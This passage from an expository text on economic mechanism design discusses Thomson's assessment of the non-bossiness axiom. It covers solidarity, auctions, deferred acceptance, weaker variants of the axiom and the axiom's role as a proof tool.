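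### Solidarity, continuity and even shares

One possible argument for non-bossiness is that several fairness conditions imply it, so it may share some of their appeal. But it applies only when a single agent's preferences change and that agent's own allotment stays the same. Thomson sees no reason why someone who cares about solidarity would limit the requirement to such cases.

Thomson suggests a broader condition with a clearer meaning. If the preferences of a group change but its members together still receive the same resources, the allotments of the people outside the group should stay the same, since neither their preferences nor their combined resources have changed. Every consistent rule satisfies this condition. So does a serial dictatorship with one fixed order, so even the broader condition does little to ensure that shares are fair.

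Non-bossiness does not rule out sudden jumps or very uneven shares, two faults of the 1981 rule that are easy to confuse with bossiness. If agent 2's share of the remainder rises smoothly with agent 1's taste for beans, the rule is continuous but still bossy. An auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid is non-bossy, but when two bids are almost equal, a change of one cent can move the object from one agent to the other. A dictatorship is non-bossy and gives everything to the same agent at every profile. If jumps or uneven shares are the real concern, Thomson recommends requiring continuity or a fairness condition such as no envy.

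*Pareto-undominated strategy-proof rules in economies with multidimensional single-peaked preferences* (2025) gives a broader version of the argument, that non-bossiness has the normative advantage of excluding rules that behave in certain "arbitrary" ways. This fits the second-choice rule well, because agent 1's second choice has no bearing on whether agent 2 or agent 3 deserves to pick next. But a sequential dictatorship, in which agent 1's pick may decide who goes next, is non-bossy and can be equally arbitrary.

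### What the requirement excludes

Thomson also argues that some bossiness is desirable. Preferences determine how scarce each good is, so a change in one agent's preferences may affect what the others should get without giving any reason to change that agent's own allotment.

The second-price auction is bossy for a good reason. If agent 1 wins and agent 2 is willing to pay $7, agent 1 pays $7, which is what agent 2 would have gained from having the object. If the object becomes worth $9 to agent 2, agent 1's win deprives agent 2 of more, so the price rises to $9, though agent 2 still gets nothing and pays nothing. Thomson cites Ashlagi and Serizawa (2012), who characterised the auction by strategy-proofness, voluntary participation and equal treatment of bidders regardless of their names. The posted prices that remain if non-bossiness is required can leave the object with somebody who values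 it less.

Deferred acceptance has a similar defence. In the earlier example, the doctor who ends up unemployed has a higher priority at a hospital than the doctor who wants to work there. The unemployed doctor's application stops the other doctor from getting that job because stability protects priorities.

Adding non-bossiness to other requirements can leave no rule that satisfies them all. When agents exchange houses and may be indifferent between some of them, some rules are efficient, strategy-proof and voluntary, but Thomson reports that none of these is non-bossy. Arribillaga and Bonifacio's impossibility theorem for dividing a single good is another example.

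These examples show that non-bossiness rules out justified as well as unjustified influence. One response is to weaken the condition. Thomson describes a version by Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2014) that applies only when an agent reorders the alternatives above its allotment, or those below it, without moving any from one side to the other. Deferred acceptance satisfies this version. The unemployed doctor can change the others' jobs only by moving a hospital from above unemployment to below it in the doctor's own ranking, a change this version does not cover.

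Raghavan instead allows influence but restricts its form, for example by ruling out circles of influence. According to Raghavan, a strategy-proof rule's pattern of influence determines whether it is efficient and whether it is weakly group strategy-proof, and the absence of circles is part of the condition for both. This approach can distinguish the second-price auction from worse rules, which non-bossiness cannot do, but it replaces one simple condition with several.

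### A tool for proofs

Thomson finds two good reasons to use non-bossiness, and both concern what it does for theorists.

One argument for requiring non-bossiness is that many other properties imply it, so a single pair of profiles at which one agent is a boss shows that a rule lacks all of them. For example, Kojima's theorem that no stable rule is non-bossy when both sides of the market report preferences also shows that no such rule is group strategy-proof, consistent or Maskin monotonic.

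The other argument for non-bossiness is that it makes classes of rules easier to analyse. Under a strategy-proof rule, an agent's report affects its own allotment in a simple way, since the agent gets its favourite from a menu, but it can affect everyone else's allotments in almost any way. Under non-bossiness, a change of report that leaves the agent's own allotment the same also leaves everyone else's the same. A proof can then replace the agent's report with a more convenient one without disturbing the rest of the allocation. Most of the characterisations in earlier sections rely on this step.

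A theorem that uses non-bossiness in this way does not show whether its conclusion depends on that assumption. Thomson hopes that later proofs will do without it, and this has happened several times. Momi first proved that efficient, strategy-proof and non-bossy rules for divisible goods are dictatorial, and later described the rules that remain when bossy ones are allowed. *Who Picks First?* cites Coreno and Balbuzanov (2026), who proved a version of the conflict between strategy-proofness and envy-freeness up to one object without assuming non-bossiness. Their result covers efficient rules in a model where the set of objects can vary.

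Some conclusions do depend on non-bossiness, such as Svensson's theorem on serial dictatorships. But adding non-bossiness to the other axioms is not always enough to characterise a rule, as Ben Zaquen and Holzman found for random serial dictatorship.

Thomson quotes Serizawa, who in 1999 called it an important question whether "a simple, weak, and economically meaningful condition" could replace non-bossiness. Auditability is a candidate for strategy-proof rules without payments. For these rules it is equivalent to non-bossiness, so it gives non-bossiness an economic meaning but is not a weaker condition.
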